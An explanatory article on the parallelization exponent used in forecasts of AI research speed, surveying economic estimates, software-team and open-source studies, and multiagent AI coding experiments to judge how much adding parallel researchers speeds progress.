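# The parallelization penalty in models of AI research speed

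## What does the parallelization exponent measure?

Forecasters use the parallelization exponent to convert a number of researchers into a speed of research. It appears in models of AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and their abilities may rise very fast. The exponent is usually written as λ (lambda) and usually lies between 0 and 1. At 1, doubling the number of researchers working in parallel doubles the speed of research. At lower values, the speed less than doubles, and the gain shrinks as the exponent falls. Economists studied this effect in human science long before anyone applied it to AI, and they call it "stepping on toes".

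The exponent matters for AI because a company that has automated its research can run as many AI researchers as its chips can support. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that number for the fictional leading company in their AI 2027 scenario. They assumed that the company would have computing power equal to ten million Nvidia H100 chips and use 5% of it to run AI researchers. That would be enough to run about 200,000 copies, each producing about 400 tokens (fragments of words) a second. They estimated that this workforce would match 50,000 agents that each finish tasks thirty times as fast as the best humans. Nobody has run a research group like that, so forecasters have no record of how much it would speed up research and need a rule to estimate it.

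### The power law

Most modellers use this one:

output = N^λ

N is the number of researchers working in parallel, as a multiple of some starting team, and output is the speed of research as a multiple of that team's speed. Doubling the number of researchers raises output from N^λ to (2N)^λ, which multiplies it by 2^λ regardless of N. If λ is 0.6, that factor is about 1.52, so research speeds up by about 52% whether the team grows from 100 researchers to 200 or from 100,000 to 200,000.

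| Researchers, as a multiple of the starting team | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 63 | 126 | 1,000 |

Choosing a λ of 0.7 instead of 0.4 makes little difference to the estimated speedup when a company doubles its research staff, but it makes the estimate eight times larger when the company multiplies its staff by a thousand. With λ at 0.6, each member of the thousandfold team contributes on average about 6% of what a member of the original team did.

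N is a ratio, so the choice of baseline matters. An exponent of 0.4 means that 1,000 researchers do 2.5 times the work of 100, which sounds reasonable. The same exponent also means that 1,000 researchers do only 16 times the work of one, which is much harder to believe. A modeller who picks 0.4 for the growth of an already large laboratory does not have to defend the second claim.

Some modellers call λ itself the "parallelization penalty". This is confusing because a lower λ means a greater loss from parallelization, so a "penalty of 0.4" is harsher than a "penalty of 0.7", and a "penalty of 1" is no penalty at all. It is clearer to call λ the "exponent" and keep "penalty" for the loss.

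### Where the loss comes from

Part of the loss comes from duplicated work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts research with ordinary production. A manufacturer who doubles every input can at least make the same goods twice, and the second batch is worth as much as the first. But if two research teams produce the same blueprint, the second copy is worth almost nothing.

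AI agents have already run into the parallelization penalty. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude model to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. As long as there were many separate tests to pass, each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents turned to compiling the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so running 16 of them gave no advantage. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handle the rest. The agents then met different bugs in different files and could work in parallel again. The agents were the same before and after, which suggests that the size of the penalty depends on how well someone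 can divide the task as well as on who does it.

The need to coordinate also makes parallel work less efficient, even when everyone works on something different. In the experiments behind Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared codebase. The researchers tracked the fraction of proposed changes that ended up in the game. This fraction fell as the groups grew, and it fell steeply for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, those models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. This result doesn't give a value of λ, because the share of accepted changes is a poor proxy for research output (the games were bad at every group size). But it does show that larger groups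 proposed more changes and wasted a growing share of their effort because their work had to fit together.

The remaining cause is that some steps must wait for earlier ones. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, build it and test it, and probably repeat the process several times. AI research has the same constraint. Some computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs side by side without making any single run shorter.

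The power law combines all of these causes into one number, and no one has derived it from them. Their effects would change differently as a team grows. Better management can reduce duplication, but a chain of unavoidable steps sets a minimum time that adding people cannot shorten. If half of a project's duration were strictly sequential, even an infinite team could only halve the total, while N^λ rises without limit, which Trammell finds implausible. The formula is a convenient summary over some range of team sizes, but it is not known how wide that range is.

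### Harder ideas, scarce compute, faster thinking

Forecasters also worry about other brakes on research, and it is easy to mistake one of them for a low λ.

The likeliest confusion is with ideas getting harder to find. λ describes what happens when more people work at the same moment. A different parameter, the difficulty exponent β (beta), describes what happens over time, as researchers use up the easy improvements. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out both in a single equation, taken from the economist Charles Jones:

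growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, E is the research effort at that moment and θ (theta) is a constant. As A rises, A^(−β) shrinks, so the same effort yields slower growth. Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff over several years and progress gets no faster. Its researchers may have got in each other's way (a low λ), or they may have faced harder problems than their predecessors did (a high β).

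λ and β are hard to distinguish using historical records. If software improves at a steady rate while effort grows, then E^λ must be rising just fast enough to cancel the fall in A^(−β). Each doubling of effort then goes with λ/β doublings of software. This ratio is r, the returns to software R&D, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. An r of 1.2 fits both λ = 0.6 with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.3 with β = 0.25. But if the laboratory suddenly had ten times as many researchers, research would go 4.0 times as fast in the first case and 2.0 times as fast in the second. To isolate λ, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and comparing how far they get in a fixed period.

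The ratio r = λ/β determines whether progress speeds up once AI does the research. Research effort E then grows in proportion to software quality A, so A can replace E in the model. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. A developer can therefore face a harsh parallelization penalty (a low λ) and still see accelerating progress, as long as new ideas get harder to find slowly enough to keep β below λ.

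This version treats thinking as the only ingredient of research. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a shortage of it can hold back a laboratory whose members never step on each other's toes. The model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes both ingredients:

research input = L^α × C^(1−α)

L is the thinking work and C is the experiment compute. The labour share α (alpha) is the weight of the thinking, which Forethought puts at 0.5. When a developer adds parallel researchers without adding experiment compute, the speedup depends on the combined exponent p, the product of λ and α. Forethought's middle estimate of p is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Doubling the researchers then speeds up software progress by 23%, compared with 52% if experiment compute placed no limit on them. With compute fixed, p also replaces λ in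 the returns to research, so r becomes p/β. Forethought's β of 0.25 gives an r of 1.2.

Two models may thus make the same assumption about parallel work even if one uses an exponent of 0.3 and the other 0.6. Comparing published values first requires checking whether each one already includes the effect of the compute shortage. Some evidence that the shortage matters comes from an analysis by the evaluation group METR (2026) of how much AI speeds up researchers at Anthropic. METR guesses that overall R&D will go twice as fast when the researchers are about 3.5 times as productive, because R&D depends on both labour and compute. Treating the researchers' gain as pure speed gives an α of about 0.55, close to Forethought's assumption.

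Serial speed, meaning how fast a single AI copy works, needs separate treatment too. Unlike thirty researchers at normal speed, one researcher who thinks thirty times as fast repeats nobody's work, attends no meetings and gets through a chain of reasoning in a thirtieth of the time. When Forethought estimates the first effects of full automation, it therefore applies λ to the number of copies and not to their speed. Thirty times as many copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3), while copies that run thirty times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5). Together, they make it about 15 times as fast. A figure like "900 times as much AI labour" is therefore ambiguous without the split between copies and speed.

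Forethought is not entirely consistent about what λ applies to. In its main equation, λ applies to the whole research input, including experiment compute, while in the estimate just described it applies only to parallel labour. Extra copies have the same effect, p, in both versions, so the difference often doesn't matter. It does matter when a developer has more copies and more experiment compute, as a developer with more chips than its rival normally would. Doubling both makes research 1.52 times as fast under the main equation and 1.74 times as fast under the other version.

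### Comparing developers

Forecasters often state the overall result as an AI R&D progress multiplier, the number of times faster a developer's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, the multiplier is 5 if one week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without. They count only AI systems from after 2024 as help, and neither side of the comparison may add much compute. The multiplier therefore covers only better algorithms. Total AI progress speeds up by less because it also depends on larger training runs.

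The multiplier compares a developer's research speed with AI to its own speed without AI. The speedup gap compares two companies in a race. It is the research speed of the leader, which has more compute, better models or both, divided by the research speed of the follower. If the leader's multiplier is 20 and the follower's is 10, and the two would have moved at the same speed without AI, the gap is 2.

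A leader with ten times the follower's compute for running AI researchers can run ten times as many copies of the same model. The exponent λ determines whether the leader's labour counts for ten times as much as the follower's or only two and a half times as much. The lower λ is, the smaller the research lead that a given lead in chips produces, and the more the outcome depends on who has the better or faster models.

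## How did economists arrive at this parameter, and how large do they find it?

Economists introduced the exponent λ in the 1990s while trying to fix a theory of economic growth. In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, a country's technology improves at a rate proportional to its number of researchers, so permanently doubling its research staff permanently doubles its growth rate. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) treats this model as the special case of the Jones equation in which λ is 1, meaning researchers never get in each other's way, and β is 0, meaning ideas never get harder to find.

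The United States does not fit Romer's model. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, reports that income per person grew by 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95% a year from 1950 to 1994. But Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. The model predicts that productivity growth would also have risen 23-fold over that period, but it fell to a little over half its earlier rate.

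Jones (1995) pointed out this conflict with the historical record and proposed a modified version of Romer's model:

new knowledge per year = θ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing knowledge, and φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries help researchers make more of them, while a negative φ means that earlier researchers have already made the easier discoveries, so the remaining ones are harder. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth-rate equation that Epoch AI uses for software, with β equal to 1 − φ.

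Romer's model sets φ at 1. If φ is below 1, β is above 0, and a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Steady growth then requires more and more researchers, and in the long run their number cannot grow faster than the population. Long-run growth in knowledge is λ/β times the population growth rate. A government that permanently raises the number of researchers speeds up growth for a while and makes the country richer, but growth eventually returns to its old rate.

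The repair depends far more on β than on λ. If β were still 0 and λ were 0.5, the 23-fold rise in research effort would have made productivity grow 4.8 times as fast, which is still far from what happened. Only a λ close to 0 would fit the data, and then hiring researchers would have almost no effect. Jones let λ fall below 1 for a separate reason. People doing research at the same time may duplicate each other's work. The long-run growth rate depends only on the ratio λ/β, so economists who studied it had little need to know λ by itself.

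### "Stepping on toes"

The size of λ began to matter when economists asked whether companies spend too much or too little on research. Jones and Williams (1997) took up that question in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, where they wrote that the duplication "might be called the stepping on toes effect", as a counterpart to the "standing on shoulders" effect of past discoveries. This is an early use of the nickname, and the tentative wording suggests that it was new. The name may be slightly older than 1997, since an earlier version of the paper was circulating by 1995. The final article appeared in 1998.

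If research output is N^λ, the last researcher to join adds λ times as much as the average researcher produces, or half as much when λ is 0.5. The new recruit may still produce as much as anyone else, but part of that output duplicates what others would have found anyway. A company that hires the recruit counts what it gains and ignores what its rivals lose, so it hires too many researchers from society's point of view. In their follow-up paper, *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams (1999) calculated that companies would cut the share of output they spend on research by a fraction 1 − λ if they took this loss into account, which is a cut of half when λ is 0.5.

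The follow-up gives two examples of duplicated research, both between separate organisations. Two researchers who do not know of each other may find the same improvement in inkjet printing, or several companies may race to patent a more powerful computer chip. An estimate of λ that includes patent races could therefore be too low for AI copies inside one company, which have no reason to race each other.

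### From productivity and patents to a number

Jones and Williams derived a rough minimum for λ from studies of how industries' productivity responds to research spending. US companies spent about 2.2% of private output on research, and productivity grew by 1.25% a year. If λ were 1, productivity growth would rise in proportion to research, so around that level, each extra percentage point of output spent on research would add 1.25/2.2, or about 0.57 percentage points, to yearly productivity growth. Jones and Williams took 0.30 as a cautious figure for the effect that economists had found. Since 0.30 is about 53% of 0.57, they concluded that λ was at least about 0.5.

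This minimum is uncertain. In the studies that Jones and Williams tabulated in 1997, the effect of an industry's own research ranged from 0.17 to 0.34, and the lowest figure would put λ at 0.30. In those that also counted research by the industry's suppliers, the total effect ranged from 0.71 to 1.07, which would put λ well above 1. Jones and Williams did not settle on a value and ran their model with λ ranging from 0 to 1. In their typical case, ideal research spending was about equal to actual spending at a λ of 0.25, 1.7 times actual spending at 0.5, and 2.6 times at 1.

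Other economists have estimated the exponent by fitting equations for the production of patents or ideas, and they usually find lower values. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists several of these estimates. Kortum used US patents, as did Hall and colleagues, while Porter and Stern, Gong and colleagues, and Abdih and Joutz used data on one or more countries.

| Study | Place | Exponent on research effort |
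|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues (1988) | United States | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| Kortum (1992 and 1993) | United States | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| Porter and Stern (2000) | OECD countries | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| Gong and colleagues (2004) | United States and Germany | 0.10 to 0.48 |
| Abdih and Joutz (2006) | International | 0.21 |

There are good reasons to distrust the patent figures. Jones and Williams objected to Kortum's estimate of about 0.2 partly because the number of patents showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century, which makes it a strange measure of a growing stock of ideas. Erdil and colleagues add that changes in patent law can move the count for reasons unrelated to research. Research effort will therefore be only weakly correlated with the patent count, and the resulting estimate of λ will be too low. Rising wages and falling average researcher quality could have a similar effect,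 because they make research effort grow more slowly than research budgets.

The most systematic summary is a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020), which Erdil and colleagues cite as evidence of fairly strong diminishing returns. It found an average exponent of only about 0.2, at which doubling research effort speeds up discovery by 15% and a thousandfold increase speeds it up by a factor of four. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, and their average combines very different kinds of studies. Estimates tended to be higher when economists measured research by the amount of labour, and when they used instrumental variables, a technique for separating cause from correlation. Both choices bring a study closer to measuring the effect of adding researchers, which is what an AI forecaster wants to know. That is a reason to expect a value above 0.2, though it doesn't establish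 how far above.

Bloom and colleagues (2020) went to the other extreme by defining research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which amounts to setting λ at 1. By this measure, US research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. With a lower λ, crowding would account for part of that fall. If λ were 0.5, the 23-fold rise in researchers would count as a 4.8-fold rise in useful effort, and productivity would have fallen by a factor of about 8.5. If λ were 0.2, it would have fallen by a factor of 3.3. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, so the paper's main conclusion does not depend on the exact value of λ. But Bloom and colleagues assumed their value, so the paper is not evidence that the parallelization penalty is small.

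### Why growth data reveal the ratio and not the exponent

Estimates of λ vary so widely largely because research effort and knowledge have both grown smoothly. With steady growth, the ratio r is the growth rate of knowledge divided by the growth rate of effort, but this calculation doesn't give λ or β separately. Erdil and colleagues apply it to the US from 1948 to 2014, when productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, and find that r is about 0.27.

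The model in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* has the same problem. Jones and Williams chose four values of λ and calculated the φ that would reproduce observed growth for each. Converting φ to β gives the first three columns below. The last column follows from λ alone.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | Research speed just after a tenfold rise in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.136 | 1.84 | 1.8 times |
| 0.50 | 0.271 | 1.84 | 3.2 times |
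| 0.75 | 0.407 | 1.84 | 5.6 times |
| 1.00 | 0.543 | 1.84 | 10 times |

(The ratio is higher than 0.27 mainly because Jones and Williams count new designs, and each design raises productivity only slightly.)

All four rows fit the same history and give the same long-run growth rate. But they imply different effects from a sudden jump in research effort, and a forecaster of automated AI research needs to predict those effects.

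To separate the two exponents, economists need periods when research effort departed from its trend, and these are rare. In the US data, the correlation between research effort and productivity is 0.974, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data are worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Estimating the equation's three unknowns from noisy data requires at least four observations.

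When they fitted the equation anyway, they got a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a harsh penalty, no penalty, or researchers making each other more productive. It is also compatible with a λ of 0, at which the number of researchers has no effect on growth. After excluding results in which λ was negative, they estimated the ratio much more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06.

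Even estimating the ratio requires matching measures of effort and knowledge. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light among their case studies, but gave up because they did not know how to add up the relevant research, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Measuring productivity can be just as hard. Chinese productivity after 1978 grew either by 3.6% a year or hardly at all, depending on which output statistics economists use.

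### Software gives a clearer but narrower answer

Erdil and colleagues had more success with Stockfish, a chess program whose developers keep detailed records. To measure its progress from 2013 to 2024, they converted gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing power. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project completed each day on its shared testing platform. These two series were much less correlated than the American ones, so they could estimate the two exponents separately. They estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, and β at 0.48.

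On this estimate, doubling the amount of testing speeds up progress by about 31%. It is the best-identified value in the survey and the only one from software with a detailed record, but it does not quite measure what extra programmers contribute, because the number of tests depends on both how many changes people propose and how much computing power is available to try them. Developers may also run more tests when opportunities to improve the program seem promising. Those opportunities would then raise both testing and progress, and the estimate would combine their effect with that of testing itself.

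For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two older fields of software, the survey had only one average rate of progress each. It combined these rates with counts of people publishing in each field and with deliberately vague starting assumptions. The middle estimates of λ ran from 1.26 to 2.14, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. The 90% range for computer vision was 0.29 to 6.0. Since the starting assumptions already had a midpoint of 1, these figures provide very little evidence about whether researchers working at the same time make each other less productive.

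Forecasters of AI progress have mostly worked with the ratio r instead. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months and compares this with the growth in the number of human researchers. It concludes that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, so r is probably above 1. That comparison bears on whether progress would keep accelerating after AI takes over the research, but it does not show how large the first jump would be when a company goes from a few hundred researchers to many thousands of AI copies.

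Dividing one growth rate by another can also give a misleading estimate of r. For Stockfish, software efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which suggests an r of 2.4, but the full fit by Erdil and colleagues gave 0.83. If a program improved itself, its progress would accelerate with an r of 2.4 and slow with an r of 0.83.

### The case for experiments

Some forecasters who have estimated r for AI software now argue that existing data are not enough to determine whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are above 1 when they use published papers to measure research effort, but the uncertainty is large. Papers are also a poor measure of effort, because a count of papers about language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature of today's models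 that owes much to work on computer vision. Counting staff and computing power at AI companies leaves out academic research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r.

The measures of progress are no better. For language models, these forecasters have only an average rate of improvement, not a year-by-year record, and they assume that progress was steady. But λ and β can't be separated when growth is steady. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may also have sped up progress, and an average over the whole period would hide that.

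How forecasters treat experiment compute can also change their estimates of r. Growth in OpenAI's staff, computing budget and software efficiency since late 2022 implies an r of just under 1. The forecasters who made this estimate put the labour share at only about a third, compared with Forethought's 0.5, so if AI researchers multiply while experiment compute stays fixed, r falls to about a third of its previous value. All of their estimates, including those based on papers, are then below 1.

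They also doubt that the Jones equation applies to such a large change. Jones built it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but forecasters now use it for increases of several orders of magnitude within a few years.

To remedy this, they propose experiments. Researchers could measure how much past software progress came from better data, since progress that depends on new data might not speed up with more thinking. They could randomly assign different computing budgets to research teams and compare their discoveries, which would show how far a shortage of compute holds research back. They could also test whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones. If the algorithms do, a company could do much of its research with little compute. This last test is the hardest to arrange, because at the largest scale it needs as much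 computing power as training a leading model, which few organisations have.

These experiments would improve estimates of r and of the labour share, but they would not measure λ because none of them varies the number of researchers. Trammell's proposed test would measure λ by comparing the progress of differently sized groups of AI agents. All the groups would start from the same software and therefore face equally hard problems at first, so differences in their early progress would come mainly from the number of agents.

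## What do studies of software and research teams show?

Some discussions of AI takeoff use an exponent of 0.4, whose origin is unclear. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used it in a comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. The post compares a company employing 4,000 human researchers with one running 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast. At 0.4, the fiftyfold rise in numbers is equivalent to only about a fivefold rise in speed (50^0.4 = 4.8). Greenblatt said that 0.4 was around the harshest penalty he had heard of, and that he believed it came from studies of software engineering.

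He did not name the studies, so the figure can't be traced further. None of the main studies of software teams reports 0.4 as its result. The closest published figure from software is Erdil and colleagues' 0.39 for Stockfish, which measures the effect of extra testing rather than extra programmers. The economists' meta-analysis found a lower average of about 0.2, which implies a larger penalty. Several studies of software teams do contain enough data to calculate an exponent, and the results range from about 0.1 to 1.3.

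Most of these studies report output per person, which is easy to convert to λ. If output per person falls as N^−b in a team of N people, total output grows as N × N^−b, or N^(1−b), so λ is 1 − b. For example, if output per person falls as N^−0.3, λ is 0.7, and doubling the team cuts each member's output by 19% but raises the team's output by 62%.

### Late projects and commercial records

The best-known claim about software teams is that adding people to a late project makes it later. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, argued this in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Newcomers have to learn the project from colleagues who would otherwise be programming. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows much faster than the team, from 45 pairs among 10 people to 190 among 20. Taken literally, Brooks's law makes λ negative for a while, because the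 larger team gets less done than the smaller one did. But Brooks was describing a sudden addition to a late project, and a team that was large from the start has no newcomers to train.

Records of finished commercial projects allow a rough estimate of λ. The figures below come from *The Impact of Team Size and Software Size on Project Delivery Rate* (2010) by ISBSG, a non-profit that collects project data from software organisations. ISBSG measures productivity as the hours of work needed to deliver one function point, a standard unit of what a program does for its users.

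| Largest size the team reached | Projects | Median hours per function point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 157 | 7.4 |
| 5 to 8 | 212 | 10.3 |
| 9 or more | 215 | 16.5 |

Calculating an exponent from this table requires guessing the typical team size in each group. If it is 2.5 people in the smallest group and 15 in the largest, then six times as many people need 2.2 times as many hours per function point, so they deliver about 2.7 times as much in the same period. Since 6^0.55 is about 2.7, λ is about 0.55. It would be 0.49 if the typical large team had 12 people and 0.61 if it had 20.

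Large projects tend to have large teams, but project size does not seem to explain the extra hours, because larger projects usually needed fewer hours per function point for a given team size. Among projects of up to 200 function points, the gap between the smallest and largest teams was 17.7 hours after ISBSG adjusted for programming language and platform, compared with 9.1 hours in the table. The penalty therefore looks larger when projects of similar size are compared. But nine people is a lot for such a small job, and a manager may have assigned them because the job was unusually hard or already late, in which case the difficulty of the job would explain both the large team and the long hours.

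The penalty also varies with the kind of work. For mainframe software, the median was 13.8 hours for the smallest teams and 18.4 hours for the largest, and the same calculation gives a λ of 0.84. Comstock, Jiang and Davies, in *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development*, noted that researchers had not agreed on how project size, team size and productivity are related.

### The dispute over open-source teams

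Open-source projects keep a public record of every change and who made it. Two groups of researchers, both with members at ETH Zurich, used these records to study how team size affects output per person and reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, counted the commits (saved sets of code changes) and the developers who made them in each five-day window of 164 projects' histories. On average, commits rose in proportion to the number of active developers raised to the power of 4/3. This is a λ of 1.33, so doubling the team multiplies its output by 2.5.

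Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) examined 58 projects and found that output per person fell as teams grew. They measured output over seven days but counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as part of the team. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), a reply to that study, lists the study's exponents. The last column converts the figure per team member to λ.

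| Output | Exponent per active developer | Exponent per team member | λ for the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | −0.24 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Characters changed | −0.36 | −0.86 | 0.14 |

These very low values of λ mostly reflect contributors who were inactive in a given week. Total commits grew as N^0.25 and commits per active developer as N^−0.24, so the number of active developers must have grown as about N^0.49. Doubling the number of contributors therefore increased the number active by only about 40%. Relative to the number of active developers, output grew with an exponent of about 0.5 for commits (0.25/0.49) and 0.3 for characters (0.14/0.50). Greenblatt's 0.4 lies between the two, though there is no evidence that it came from these data.

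Sornette and colleagues had the opposite problem, because they counted only people who committed something in the same five days. In a busy week, such as the one before a release, more developers commit and each of them commits more. Output would then rise faster than the number of active developers even if developers didn't make each other more productive.

Maillart and Sornette blamed the disagreement largely on the choice of projects. Of the 164 projects in the first study, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes and his colleagues deliberately chose projects with more than 50. In the first study's own data, the exponent fell to around 1 or less once more than 30 to 50 developers were active.

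Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this explanation by applying each group's method to the other group's projects. With Sornette's method, 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects still showed output growing faster than the team. With Scholtes's method, 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's sample showed output growing more slowly than the team. The disagreement therefore comes mostly from the methods, and only in small part from the choice of projects.

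Gut and Goldman found a flaw in each method. Sornette and colleagues had apparently averaged only the exponents that differed from zero with high statistical confidence, which excludes many low ones. Including the rest lowered the average by about 15%, which would reduce 1.33 to roughly 1.14. Scholtes and colleagues had included the first days of each project, when a few developers often upload code they wrote elsewhere, making small teams look extraordinarily productive. Dropping the first 330 days raised the number of projects with faster-than-proportional growth from 29 to 76, out of a little over 200.

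Even with both corrections and the same pool of projects, about 85% of projects showed faster-than-proportional growth under one method and 37% under the other. The most obvious remaining difference between the methods is that one counts a team over 5 days and the other over 295. Gut and Goldman did not test how much of the gap comes from this difference.

There is also a reason to doubt that a λ above 1 would carry over to AI. Sornette and colleagues suggested that developers may prompt each other to do more, but also that a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally prolific. In many open-source projects, a handful of people make most of the commits, so the total depends heavily on whether the project has attracted one of them. A company that runs more copies of the same model does not improve its chances in this way, because the copies differ from each other much less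 than volunteers do. (Prolific individuals can't be the whole story, however. For the Apache web server, they would account for an exponent of about 1.1, and the measured one was 1.5.)

### A broader sample of projects

In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) avoided several of these problems. They sampled 201 projects across ten bands of team size, from 2 to 1,711 people, so that the many tiny projects on the code-hosting site GitHub could not dominate the result. They excluded the largest and smallest commits to limit the effect of uploaded code. They also measured team size and output over the same 42 weeks, so a developer who contributed only once counted towards both.

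Output per person fell as team size increased, with an exponent between −0.20 and −0.34 across eight measures, including commits, lines and characters. That gives a λ of 0.66 to 0.80, the most credible range from any study of software teams. Team size explained at most about a tenth of the variation in productivity, so the range describes an average across very different projects.

The same paper also reports estimates that imply a lower range for λ. These hold constant how many colleagues' code a typical developer edited and what share of edits changed someone else's code. The exponents then fall to between −0.36 and −0.52, for a λ of 0.48 to 0.64, and doubling the team cuts output per person by 22% to 30%. But adding people changes how a team works, and λ should include the effects of that change. The higher range, estimated without these controls, is therefore the better match for a forecaster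 who wants to know what happens when a team grows.

Editing other people's code is a plausible cause of the fall in output per person. Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer (2019), in *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net*, distinguished between developers' work revising their own code and their work revising colleagues' code in six open-source projects. Their results support the idea that the need to coordinate causes much of the fall.

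A single exponent may not describe all 201 projects. When Gote and colleagues allowed the relationship to curve, the loss grew with team size. For lines of code, their fitted curve implies a λ of about 0.9 for a team of 10, 0.6 for a team of 100 and 0.3 for a team of 1,000. The last value is uncertain because only 21 projects had more than 443 members. The curve also disappeared when they held working patterns constant. If the curve is real, the average understates the penalty for the largest teams, which most resemble an AI company.

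### Research groups

Evidence from science is closer to the work that forecasters care about, but harder to turn into a number. *Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) studied 398 leaders of life-science groups in the United Kingdom. Larger groups published more papers, but a group twice the size published less than twice as many.

They concluded that funders would get more output by paying for more group leaders with small groups than by enlarging groups, unless a postdoc or PhD student costs less than 20% as much as a leader. This suggests that an extra member adds about a fifth as much output as an extra leader. If so, and if each member adds the same amount, a group of five would produce 1.8 times as much as a leader alone (1 + 4 × 0.2) and a group of ten would produce 2.8 times as much. Doubling the group from five to ten would then multiply output by 1.56, which corresponds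 to a λ of 0.64.

The exponent in this calculation is below 1 only because groups grow by adding junior people, who each produce less than the leader, and not because members slow each other down. AI copies of equal ability would not differ in output this way, so a forecaster who used 0.64 for them would include a penalty that does not apply.

Other studies of research groups differ on whether a penalty exists. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviewed 51 papers, including 12 that studied research teams and each reached one overall conclusion. Of those 12, three found that larger teams were more productive for their size, three found that they were less productive, three found no difference, two found that medium-sized teams did best, and one was unclear. Of the 13 papers on whole universities and institutes, nine found that larger ones were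 more productive for their size. Larger institutions can share equipment and may attract better scientists, and either advantage could hide a parallelization penalty.

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017; published in *Nature* in 2019) used data on more than 50 million teams and found that small teams tended to disrupt existing ideas while large teams tended to develop them. It measured this with a disruption index, based on how later authors cite a paper. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the earlier work it built on, and as developing existing ideas if they cite both.

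The finding is now disputed. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) argues that the apparent advantage of small teams in scientific papers is largely an artefact of measurement. The critics say that the original index depends on the length of a paper's reference list, and that large teams are more disruptive on an alternative index. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that the alternative index mistakes developmental work for disruptive work. They also report that large teams remain more likely to produce strongly developmental papers after controlling for reference-list length. Wu also worked on the original study.

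Neither index gives a value of λ, because both describe the character of a paper rather than its authors' contribution per person. Even if small teams are better at producing new directions, a company with 10,000 AI researchers could organise them into 1,000 groups of ten. The finding would then be a reason to avoid one enormous team, but it would not limit what the company could do with more researchers.

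### From one team to a whole company

Counts of commits and papers are imperfect measures of progress. They include duplicated work, because two papers on the same discovery both count. They may also reflect volume more than value. In the British groups, citations and journal standing were only extremely weakly related to group size. Both problems suggest that λ is lower for research progress than for papers or code.

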